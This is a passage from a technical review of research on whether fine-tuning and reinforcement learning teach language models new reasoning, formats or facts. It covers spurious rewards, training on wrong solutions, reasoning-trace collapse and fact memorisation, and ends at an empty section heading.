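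Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500. This undermines the claim that fine-tuning teaches only a format, but it doesn't show that the models learned new ways to reason. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to apply existing ability more effectively.

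### Isolating the shallow part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. At each step, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze all the layers of the base model that produce h, and trained only an addition to the final matrix:

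scores = (W + ΔW) × h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of the tuned model as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL = Σ p_tuned × log(p_tuned / p_base), summed over all possible next tokens

The researchers trained only on the tuned model's own outputs, because outside answers could have introduced new knowledge. They call whatever ΔW captures "superficial knowledge" because ΔW can change the choice of words but not how the earlier layers process the text.

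ΔW recovered nearly all of the safety improvement seen in the official tuned versions. The share of harmful requests to which Llama 2 7B gave an answer with the worst harm rating fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat version. For Mistral 7B it fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official tuned version. Scores for toxic language fell to zero in every model tested. However, the safety test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have scored perfectly.

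A gap remained on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table gives scores in percent, and the last column is the share of the full gain that ΔW recovered.

| Test and model | Base model | With ΔW only | Fully tuned | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% |
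| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 33 | 64 | 75 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 3B | 40 | 65 | 74 | 74% |

The 58% average for mathematics covers only the two Llama models. Mistral and Qwen started with higher scores and recovered much less, possibly because they had less to gain from simply writing out their steps. The TruthfulQA figures come from 100 questions, so the gap for Llama 2 7B is two answers.

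One GSM8K problem illustrates the effect of ΔW. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With ΔW, it begins "To find the total cost" and correctly calculates the subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but adds them incorrectly to get $894. The fully tuned model gets the right total, $694.

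Chen and colleagues treat the layout as superficial and the addition as deep. But the model with ΔW also multiplied each price by the right quantity, which the base model had not done. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so a change in the opening words can bring out a method of solving the problem. ΔW therefore elicits some skill as well as changing the format.

A version of the method that works on the token scores, without using h, supports this interpretation. Chen and colleagues extracted the change from Llama 2 7B and applied it to the 13B model, whose GSM8K score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. With the same change, the 7B model scored only 11.1%. The 13B model probably scored higher because of ability it already had.

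### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the debate went in circles because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format". Their replacement is task complexity. A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input and a rule that scores each answer. For a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define:

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

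C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest such program that can also use θ

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

The last quantity is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many tasks C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small. A program that solves school mathematics from scratch would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic, while a program with access to a pretrained model may only have to call it in the right way.

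Nobody can compute the shortest length, so the researchers built many programs and kept the shortest they found for each score. This gives an upper limit on the complexity. Their programs adapt a model in three ways:

- A data program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
- An adapter program contains the finished weights of an adapter, such as a LoRA.
- A prompt program contains instructions or worked examples and puts them in front of each question.

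Data and prompt programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A passage to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes very few bits. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

Prompt programs were usually best at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths and adapter programs at the longest. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. By comparison, Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 24 terabytes of data.

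Most of the 4,358-bit program that brought the largest model to 72.2% is Python script rather than information about mathematics. The script takes 3,704 bits in a prompt program and 2,832 in a data program, and an adapter program's script alone would be longer than 4,358 bits. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or 190 bytes, for the prompt or the examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. (Post-training is all training after the main training on raw text, including SFT and RL.) The best program they found for an untrained Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K. The best for the pretrained version scored 67.6%, but was about 5 million bits long. For post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. They conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and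 that post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

That comparison has two problems. The post-training data included GSM8K training questions and exercises modelled on the instruction-following test, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the program lengths for pretrained models are also probably far too high. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all its weights. Since the training data takes up only about 30 million bits, a program that repeated the training run should be much shorter. A drop is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

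### What a short program can contain

The length of a program limits how much information it adds, but not what kind. For example, 190 bytes is enough for any of three different kinds of prompt. A prompt that specifies a final line with "Answer:" and a letter describes a format. "Substitute your result back into the equation and check it" describes a skill, at least to a model that can carry it out. "Solve this as a careful mathematician would" refers to something the model has already learned, which could be a tone of voice, a habit of checking or both, without explaining a method.

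Formats can also be long. A hospital's coding manual may contain hundreds of pages of conventions that no model could predict, and a program that taught them all would be large even though it added no medical reasoning. So the program's size in bits doesn't show whether the model learned a format or something else.

The definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra's finding by saying that higher scores may simply require longer programs. They answer Chen's by saying that an ability can be easy to reach even if the output layer alone isn't enough to reach it, and their own programs were shorter and more accurate than that method's. Both replies are reasonable, but they decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. A model that needs a megabyte to learn a task could therefore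 count as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

### Rewards that contain no information

Researchers can also limit what a model can learn from RL by making the reward meaningless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those with above-average rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched wrong labels raised it by 24.1 points, random rewards by 21.4, and rewarding only the format by 13.8.

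Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so a model can make most of the usual gain on this test without learning mathematics from the reward. Format alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since rewarding format directly produced a smaller one.

The effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest newer than the model.

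*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. As a side effect, clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, arguing that the clipping effect is too small and that some models from other families also improve. It attributes the gain to the strength of the starting model. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards rarely reinforce a mistake.

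*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the original result to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards. This is strong evidence that memorization inflated the original result, but memorization can't explain every case.

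Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too. They trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its development. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random ones 4.3. Random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a version saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had switched to more carefully selected, task-focused data.

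The 26.8-point gain is not robust. Four of the eight runs produced most of it, and it was the highest average effect among twelve versions from this later stage, the lowest being a loss of 11.8 points. This may be why other researchers saw little improvement in OLMo 2.

The paper's most informative experiment replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. But the fully random condition also had 32 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

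Practice on meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong. Mao and colleagues say the model may have learned only a more reliable way to produce answers.

The starting score matters here too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base scores in several RL papers, including the one on spurious rewards, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that the papers' base scores were too low, and propose that RL should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

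## Do worked solutions teach reasoning even when their content is wrong?

In mathematics, worked solutions often teach reasoning even when their content is wrong. Several teams have fine-tuned models only on solutions with wrong final answers, and the models got most of the improvement that correct solutions would have given. But many of those solutions had only a few mistakes. When the steps are wrong throughout, or in the wrong order, most or all of the improvement disappears.

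The evidence comes from corruption experiments, in which researchers damage one property of a set of worked solutions, such as the correctness of the final answer, and leave the rest unchanged. They then train copies of the same model on the intact and damaged versions. If the model trained on the damaged version shows the same gain, the gain didn't depend on that property. If the gain disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the damaged text may have taught the model a bad habit.

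### Damaging the content or the order of the steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The solutions, written by a reasoning model, were long and included false starts, checks and changes of approach. This training raised the model's average score on four mathematics tests from 54.2 to 66.3. (The paper reports a starting average of 56.7, but the four scores it lists average 54.2.) When the model was instead trained on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers, the average reached 63.1.

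The researchers then damaged the correct solutions in other ways. They replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but". To damage the structure, they split the reasoning into steps and shuffled them, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from solutions to other problems, leaving the write-up after the reasoning intact. The table gives the average score after training, with the share of digits, sentences or steps affected in brackets.

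| Change | Partial change | Complete change |
|---|---|---|
| Digits replaced at random | 64.5 (20%), 64.2 (50%), 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Sentences with keywords removed | 62.3 (20%), 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%), 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%), 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced with others | 63.7 (33%), 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. "Minimal" seems too strong, because training on wrong final answers removes about a quarter of the gain. But differences of about three points could easily be noise. Most of the loss from wrong answers comes from three questions on AIME 2024, and removing 20% of the keyword sentences seemed to do more harm than removing all of them. The losses of ten points or more from completely damaging the structure are much less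 likely to be noise.

The digit results are less surprising because randomizing 70% of the digits damages the content without removing it. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the original digit still appears 37% of the time, and each of the other nine appears only 7% of the time. A model that learned these odds and chose the most probable digit would still choose the right one. When every digit is random, the right digit is no more likely than any other, and the score falls to 2.7.

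The model also picked up bad habits from the structural changes. After training on fully shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on steps from other problems, it would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1". This probably explains why some versions scored below the untrained model. The experiment shows that a model needs coherent solutions to learn from, but it doesn't show that the model learns only coherence from them.

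### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. Across several base models, training on the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that came from training on the correct ones. On tests of science, programming and general knowledge, models trained on the two sets usually had average scores within about a point of each other.

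The models didn't seem to memorise the mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems it had trained on, and found that training on wrong solutions had raised its accuracy by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for correct ones. One possible reason is that a model's wrong answers to the same problem often differ, which leaves no single error to memorise. A model might well memorise a false claim about a drug if many solutions repeated it in the same form.

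Yu and colleagues also trained two models only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The models improved about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems. With the total number of solutions held roughly constant, 500 problems worked about as well as 16,000. If the models were mainly learning mathematical facts, a wider range of problems should have helped. The researchers conclude that the models learned to organise what they already knew into long, structured reasoning.

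Training on a smaller model's wrong solutions can improve a larger model. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason through RL. The two models started with almost the same average score on five tests, 30.71% for the larger and 30.86% for the smaller. Training on only the wrong solutions raised the larger model's score to 43.77%, compared with 50.76% for only the correct solutions and 45.57% for all of them.

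Some of the 13-point gain probably comes from learning the answer format. On the GPQA science test, the model started at 14.14%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 35.86%. GPQA and the Minerva mathematics test account for 70% of the total gain, while the gain on AMC was a single question. The same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, so it seems unusually easy to improve. But Yuan and colleagues trained two larger models on solutions by other teachers, and these also kept about 80% of the gain when trained only on wrong solutions.

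The teacher's way of solving problems mattered more than its accuracy. Training on solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 71.2% on MATH, compared with 67.2% for solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, even though the larger teacher was better at mathematics.

### How wrong is a wrong solution?

A wrong final answer is weak evidence about the steps before it. In a 20-step solution where each step has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance of at least one error, but on average 19 of the steps are right. Flawed steps can also lead to a right answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model counted some combinations twice and missed others, but still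 got the right total of nine. The researchers read ten of this model's solutions with correct answers and judged four fundamentally flawed. They also read ten with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems.

To test how much error in its training solutions a model can tolerate, they had a larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these and ordinary solutions with correct answers. Its best score on MATH fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Before this training, the model scored 12%.

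This is strong evidence against the claim that structure matters but content doesn't. A solution full of invented formulas can still have an orderly layout, yet training on such solutions did harm. Structure and content are also hard to separate in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because shuffling can put a step before the one it depends on. It seems that models can learn from reasoning with scattered mistakes, as long as most of it is coherent. *EntroCoT* (2026) supports this with a method that looks for solutions with right answers but wrong intermediate steps. Removing those solutions gave better results than training on the full set.

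### Is the gain just familiar text?

Another explanation, from Chandra and colleagues, is that models learn more easily from text resembling their own. They compared training on correct human-written solutions with training on solutions from a larger Gemma model. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions and 40% after training on its wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39%, 58% and 59%, respectively. The differences were smaller on MATH, where Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, no better than it did without training when prompted with four worked examples.

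The token loss before training supports this explanation. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the larger model's solutions, whether right or wrong. The researchers also had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail, and the score rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each score is the best at any point in training, which tends to overstate the performance of all the methods.

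But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The solutions that were wrong throughout had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the correct ones, but led to a score of 8% instead of 23%. Correctness also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions brought Gemma-2-2B to 36% and wrong ones to 16%, although the same model had written both. Familiar text is probably easier to learn from, whether what it teaches is useful or harmful.

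*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's own reasoning is better training material than a stronger model's. After training on shortened versions of its own reasoning, their model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on another competition, HMMT 2025. After training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, it scored 43.3% and 26.7%. However, a different set of outside solutions gave 46.6% and 50.0%, only about one question worse on each 30-question test.

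### Is it extra computation?

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more before answering gives it more computation. This extra computation could help even if the words are meaningless. The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond Semantics*, by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), who trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes.

Each of their 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log of a search for the shortest path, and the path itself. The search algorithm, A*, repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The log records both numbers for each cell, so a program can check whether the log is valid. In a "swapped" version of the data, the researchers gave each maze the log from a different maze but kept the correct path.

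On new mazes of the same kind, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, compared with 79.9% for one trained on correct logs and 83.3% for one trained on swapped logs. On a second family of mazes, training on swapped logs gave 89.1% and training on correct logs gave 56.2%. None of the logs written by the models trained on swapped logs were valid for the maze in question. These models had no pretraining, so the logs can't have drawn out an ability they already had.

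RL also improved the answers without improving the logs. In the second family, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% for the model trained on correct logs, but the share of that model's correct answers with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The result doesn't carry over well to a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 mazes, with the logs written in plain English. The results are consistent with those from the small models only in comparison with the untrained model, although the researchers describe them as largely consistent. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved, by type of test maze.

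| Training data | Same type as in training | Long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| Paths alone | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct logs and paths | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped logs and paths | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Swapped logs were no better than no logs in any of these columns, but correct logs helped a lot on mazes with long corridors. Extra tokens alone did not improve this model's results, though the model may have seen mazes in pretraining.

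The mathematics results also suggest that extra computation isn't the full explanation. The model that Li and colleagues trained on shuffled steps wrote longer responses than the one trained on intact solutions, but scored only about two points higher than before training. Training on solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted made responses nine times as long as before training, and the average score fell slightly. In the small maze models, the length of the log barely correlated with how much searching the maze required. So these models weren't doing more work on harder mazes, although having any log at all could still help.

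For pretrained models, then, the most plausible reading is that worked solutions teach a habit of sustained reasoning, using steps the model could already carry out. Li and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned model did about as well on OlympiadBench as the original model did with 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and a checker picking the best, which fits this reading. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the same kind of training.

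### When fine-tuning removes the reasoning

If written reasoning is partly a habit, further training should be able to break it. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested this with four reasoning models that normally write their reasoning in a separate, tagged block before they answer. They fine-tuned the models on chemistry questions whose answers contained an explanation but no such block. They counted a reasoning trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, even if the reasoning was poor.

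In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a valid trace fell to zero, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Accuracy alone would have made the fine-tuning look successful. The models may still have reasoned in the explanations that came with their answers, so the missing traces don't show that they had stopped reasoning altogether.

The habit also weakened in mathematics, which the training data didn't cover. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B produced a valid trace in only 60% of its responses, and its overall accuracy was 80%. It was right 98% of the time when it produced a valid trace, which implies an accuracy of only about 53% when it didn't. Perhaps it skipped the trace more often on hard questions, but the 98% suggests that it kept much of its mathematical ability. In a transfer matrix, the drop in accuracy would look like damage to that ability from training on chemistry.

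Small formatting changes in the chemistry data affected how often the models produced valid reasoning traces. When the data had no reasoning tags, the share of valid traces from Llama-R1-8B fell to zero on chemistry questions and 58% on GSM8K. With an empty pair of tags before each answer, the shares were 71% and 100%. Qwen3-8B did better without the tags. Both versions of the data contained the same chemistry, so what the models learned about the subject can't explain these differences.

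Twist and colleagues often prevented the collapse by leaving the empty block out of the loss, so that they no longer trained the model to leave it empty. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this kept the share of valid traces high on GSM8K and preserved many more in chemistry. It worked less well for Olmo-3-7B, which tended to stop partway through its traces. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5-mini to the training data brought Llama-R1-8B close to 100% valid traces on every test, but left Olmo-3-7B with only 22% on GSM8K.

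Writing out reasoning therefore behaves much like a format that a modest amount of training can switch on or off. The reasoning itself can still be bad, as the solutions with invented formulas show. If a reasoning model scores lower after fine-tuning, developers should check how often it still writes out its reasoning before concluding that it has lost a skill.

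## Can fine-tuning add facts that the model can then use?

Fine-tuning can teach a model thousands of new facts, and the model can then repeat nearly all of them, but it often can't use them to work out anything else. Training on wrong solutions can improve a model's mathematics because the model already has most of what it needs, but a new fact has to come from the training data.

Studies that seem to disagree about whether fine-tuning adds knowledge have often tested different outcomes. Suppose the fine-tuning data pairs the question "Which drug targets the gene IGFBP3?" with the answer "Mecasermin". The model may learn to answer only that exact question, or it may also answer a reworded version, such as "Name a drug that acts on IGFBP3". It may also combine this fact with another. If it has learned separately that IGFBP3 is active in embryos, it could answer "Mecasermin" when asked for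 a drug that targets a gene active in embryos.

### New facts are slow to learn and can damage old ones

The best-known evidence against adding facts this way comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They first tested which factual questions their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

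The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions about other facts usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

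K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned, and U is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned. A model that had learned a training set of only known facts should score 44.2%, and one that had learned only unknown facts should score 28.6%. Gekhman and colleagues count the lost accuracy as hallucination because the model gets questions wrong that it could have answered from pretraining. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had originally known best.

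They conclude that models get their facts mostly from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better. But the model eventually learned all the unknown facts.

The damage is also avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In some runs they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, or only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

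| Weights trained | New facts in the training data | Known facts left out of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8 |

The attention-only model learned almost no new facts, but it answered 94.6% of the training questions whose answers it knew before fine-tuning. So a model can learn the format of a question-answering task without learning the facts in it.

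Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the forgetting by penalising the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Its score on old facts then fell by about 2 points, compared with about 15 without the penalty, and it learned nearly as many new facts.

Names that resemble real ones seem to cause most of the damage. Teaching the model that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no harm, even when there were a million of them. This suggests that the errors don't come from the model running out of space to store facts, since the identifiers should then have done harm too.

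### How much an adapter can store

An adapter has far fewer weights than the full model, so it could have less room to store new facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this limit by training adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens. Pretraining doesn't help a model predict such sequences, so any improvement in prediction must come from what the adapter has stored.

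LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight on a very small model, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits per weight, the 3 million weights in the rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about 25,000 facts of 30 bytes each. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model Tan and colleagues tested has 1.5 billion parameters, but it suggests that storage capacity is rarely the main obstacle to adding facts.

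The measurements also help with an older dispute about whether LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning. Research from 2024 found that it learns less, while Thinking Machines reported that the two match when the adapter covers enough layers. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-16 adapter stored 86% as much per weight as full fine-tuning, and a rank-1 adapter about 60%. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that total capacity rises with rank, but that low ranks store the most per weight. The results on storage per weight may differ because of the amount of data, since a large adapter trained on a small set of facts has unused capacity.

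How much an adapter stores also depends on which layers it is added to. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of similar size on the attention layers stored 0.53. This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that training attention alone adds almost no facts.

The training method makes an even bigger difference. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in the training data, each as the answer to a question such as "What is the code of user80400?", and trained the same adapter with SFT or with the RL method GRPO. SFT stored 92% of the information in the codes and GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses under GRPO were right, so it rarely got a reward to learn from. RL of this kind is a very poor way to add new facts, though it can strengthen facts that the model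 already produces fairly often.

### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied what happens after a model has memorised a fact. They call the difference between recalling facts and reasoning with them the Knowing–Using Gap. They took their facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before training, six Qwen and Llama models answered about 4% to 6% of a sample of questions about these facts, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

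After training, the researchers asked two kinds of question that the models had not been trained on. Chaining questions require an intermediate answer. In the embryo example, the model must get from embryos to IGFBP3 and then from IGFBP3 to Mecasermin. Intersection questions ask what two things have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug Acitretin and that it carries Propiolactone, and the test asks which protein carries both. The model can answer correctly by repeating either trained answer, so an intersection question is closer to a reworded question than to a real inference.

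The table shows results, in percent, for models that learned 1,000 biomedical facts at once. The last two columns show chaining accuracy when the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning, and when the researchers altered the model's internal states.

| Model | Trained facts | Intersection | Chaining | Chaining with written reasoning | Chaining with best alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
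| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 79.3 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.7 | 79.8 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 |

Without help, none of the six models got more than 18.2% of the chaining questions right in either domain. Training on more facts didn't help. In separate runs, where a model learned only the facts behind a single question, full fine-tuning brought the two smaller Qwen models to about 60%. The scoring was more lenient in those runs, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

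Written reasoning closed much of the gap for the 7B model. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", the rest of the problem is a question from its training data. This is a reason to be careful about calling such facts unusable, especially as these models are small and had no training in long reasoning. But on intersection questions, asking for written reasoning cut the 7B model's score from 77.4% to 39.8%. Some of that drop may be a format problem, because the scoring software rejected any response without the label "Answer:".

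To find out where the facts were, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, the token's internal state. For a question about embryos, the method works like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the question and save the state of the word "embryo" after one layer, the source.
2. Run the same question again, but after another layer, the target, overwrite the state of "embryo" with the saved one.
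3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the answer is now right.
4. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers, and for copies of the model saved during training.

The state comes from the same model and the same question, so the method adds no outside information. If the answer becomes right, the model already had the fact in some form but wasn't using it.

Self-patching rarely helped before the model had memorised the facts, but it often helped around the time of memorisation. Among Llama 3.1 8B runs that eventually learned to answer the chaining question, patching between some pair of layers already gave the right answer at that point in 73% of cases, compared with 12% for the unaltered model. Working pairs also appeared in the runs that never learned to answer it. Dai and colleagues suggest that training stalls because the loss on a memorised fact is close to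 zero, so further training barely changes the weights.

The best source layers were either early or late, and the best targets were in the middle. Patching into late layers didn't help. The researchers conclude that the model stores the fact outside the middle layers, where it does the reasoning. Extra computation could also explain why late sources work, because moving a late state back to the middle lets the model process it twice. But it can't explain why early sources work too, since moving an early state forward skips layers.

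The scores for the best alteration are an upper limit, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. The 3B model has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 possible pairs. As a control, the researchers inserted states from unrelated questions, which brought the 3B model to only 18.4%. But that control had one try per layer instead of one per pair, so it had fewer chances to succeed by luck.

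Dai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the middle-layer state of the key word towards its later state. This is a better test of their explanation because the method doesn't require knowing the answer. Chaining accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, with little effect on memorisation. These gains support the explanation, though both models still got more than four in five questions wrong.

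### Why some old facts help with new ones

How a model stored facts in pretraining also affects what it can learn later. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with facts about an invented novel in which every place has an animal emblem. All places on the same continent share an emblem, but the model isn't told this rule. They fine-tuned models on examples such as Paris and its emblem, the crab, then asked for the emblem of a place that wasn't in the training data, such as Munich. A model can get this right only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

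They repeated the experiment with 70 relations, such as the one between a company and its headquarters city, and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but accuracy on new subjects varied a lot between relations.

The best predictor of a fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects was how well a simple classifier could read the original answer from the base model's internal state. The classifier only computes weighted sums, so it works well when the model's knowledge is represented linearly. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new subjects, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for the base model's ability to recall the original facts was 0.63 to 0.74. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also tended to match the classifier's mistakes more than they matched the base model's.

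So a base model may recall two sets of facts equally well and still be able to build on only one of them. This fits the pretraining view, because what the model can do with new facts depends on structure already present before fine-tuning. But the evidence is correlational, and no one has yet shown that making a relation more linear would improve the result. Inferring Munich's emblem is also a different task from chaining two new facts.

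### Adding a skill vector

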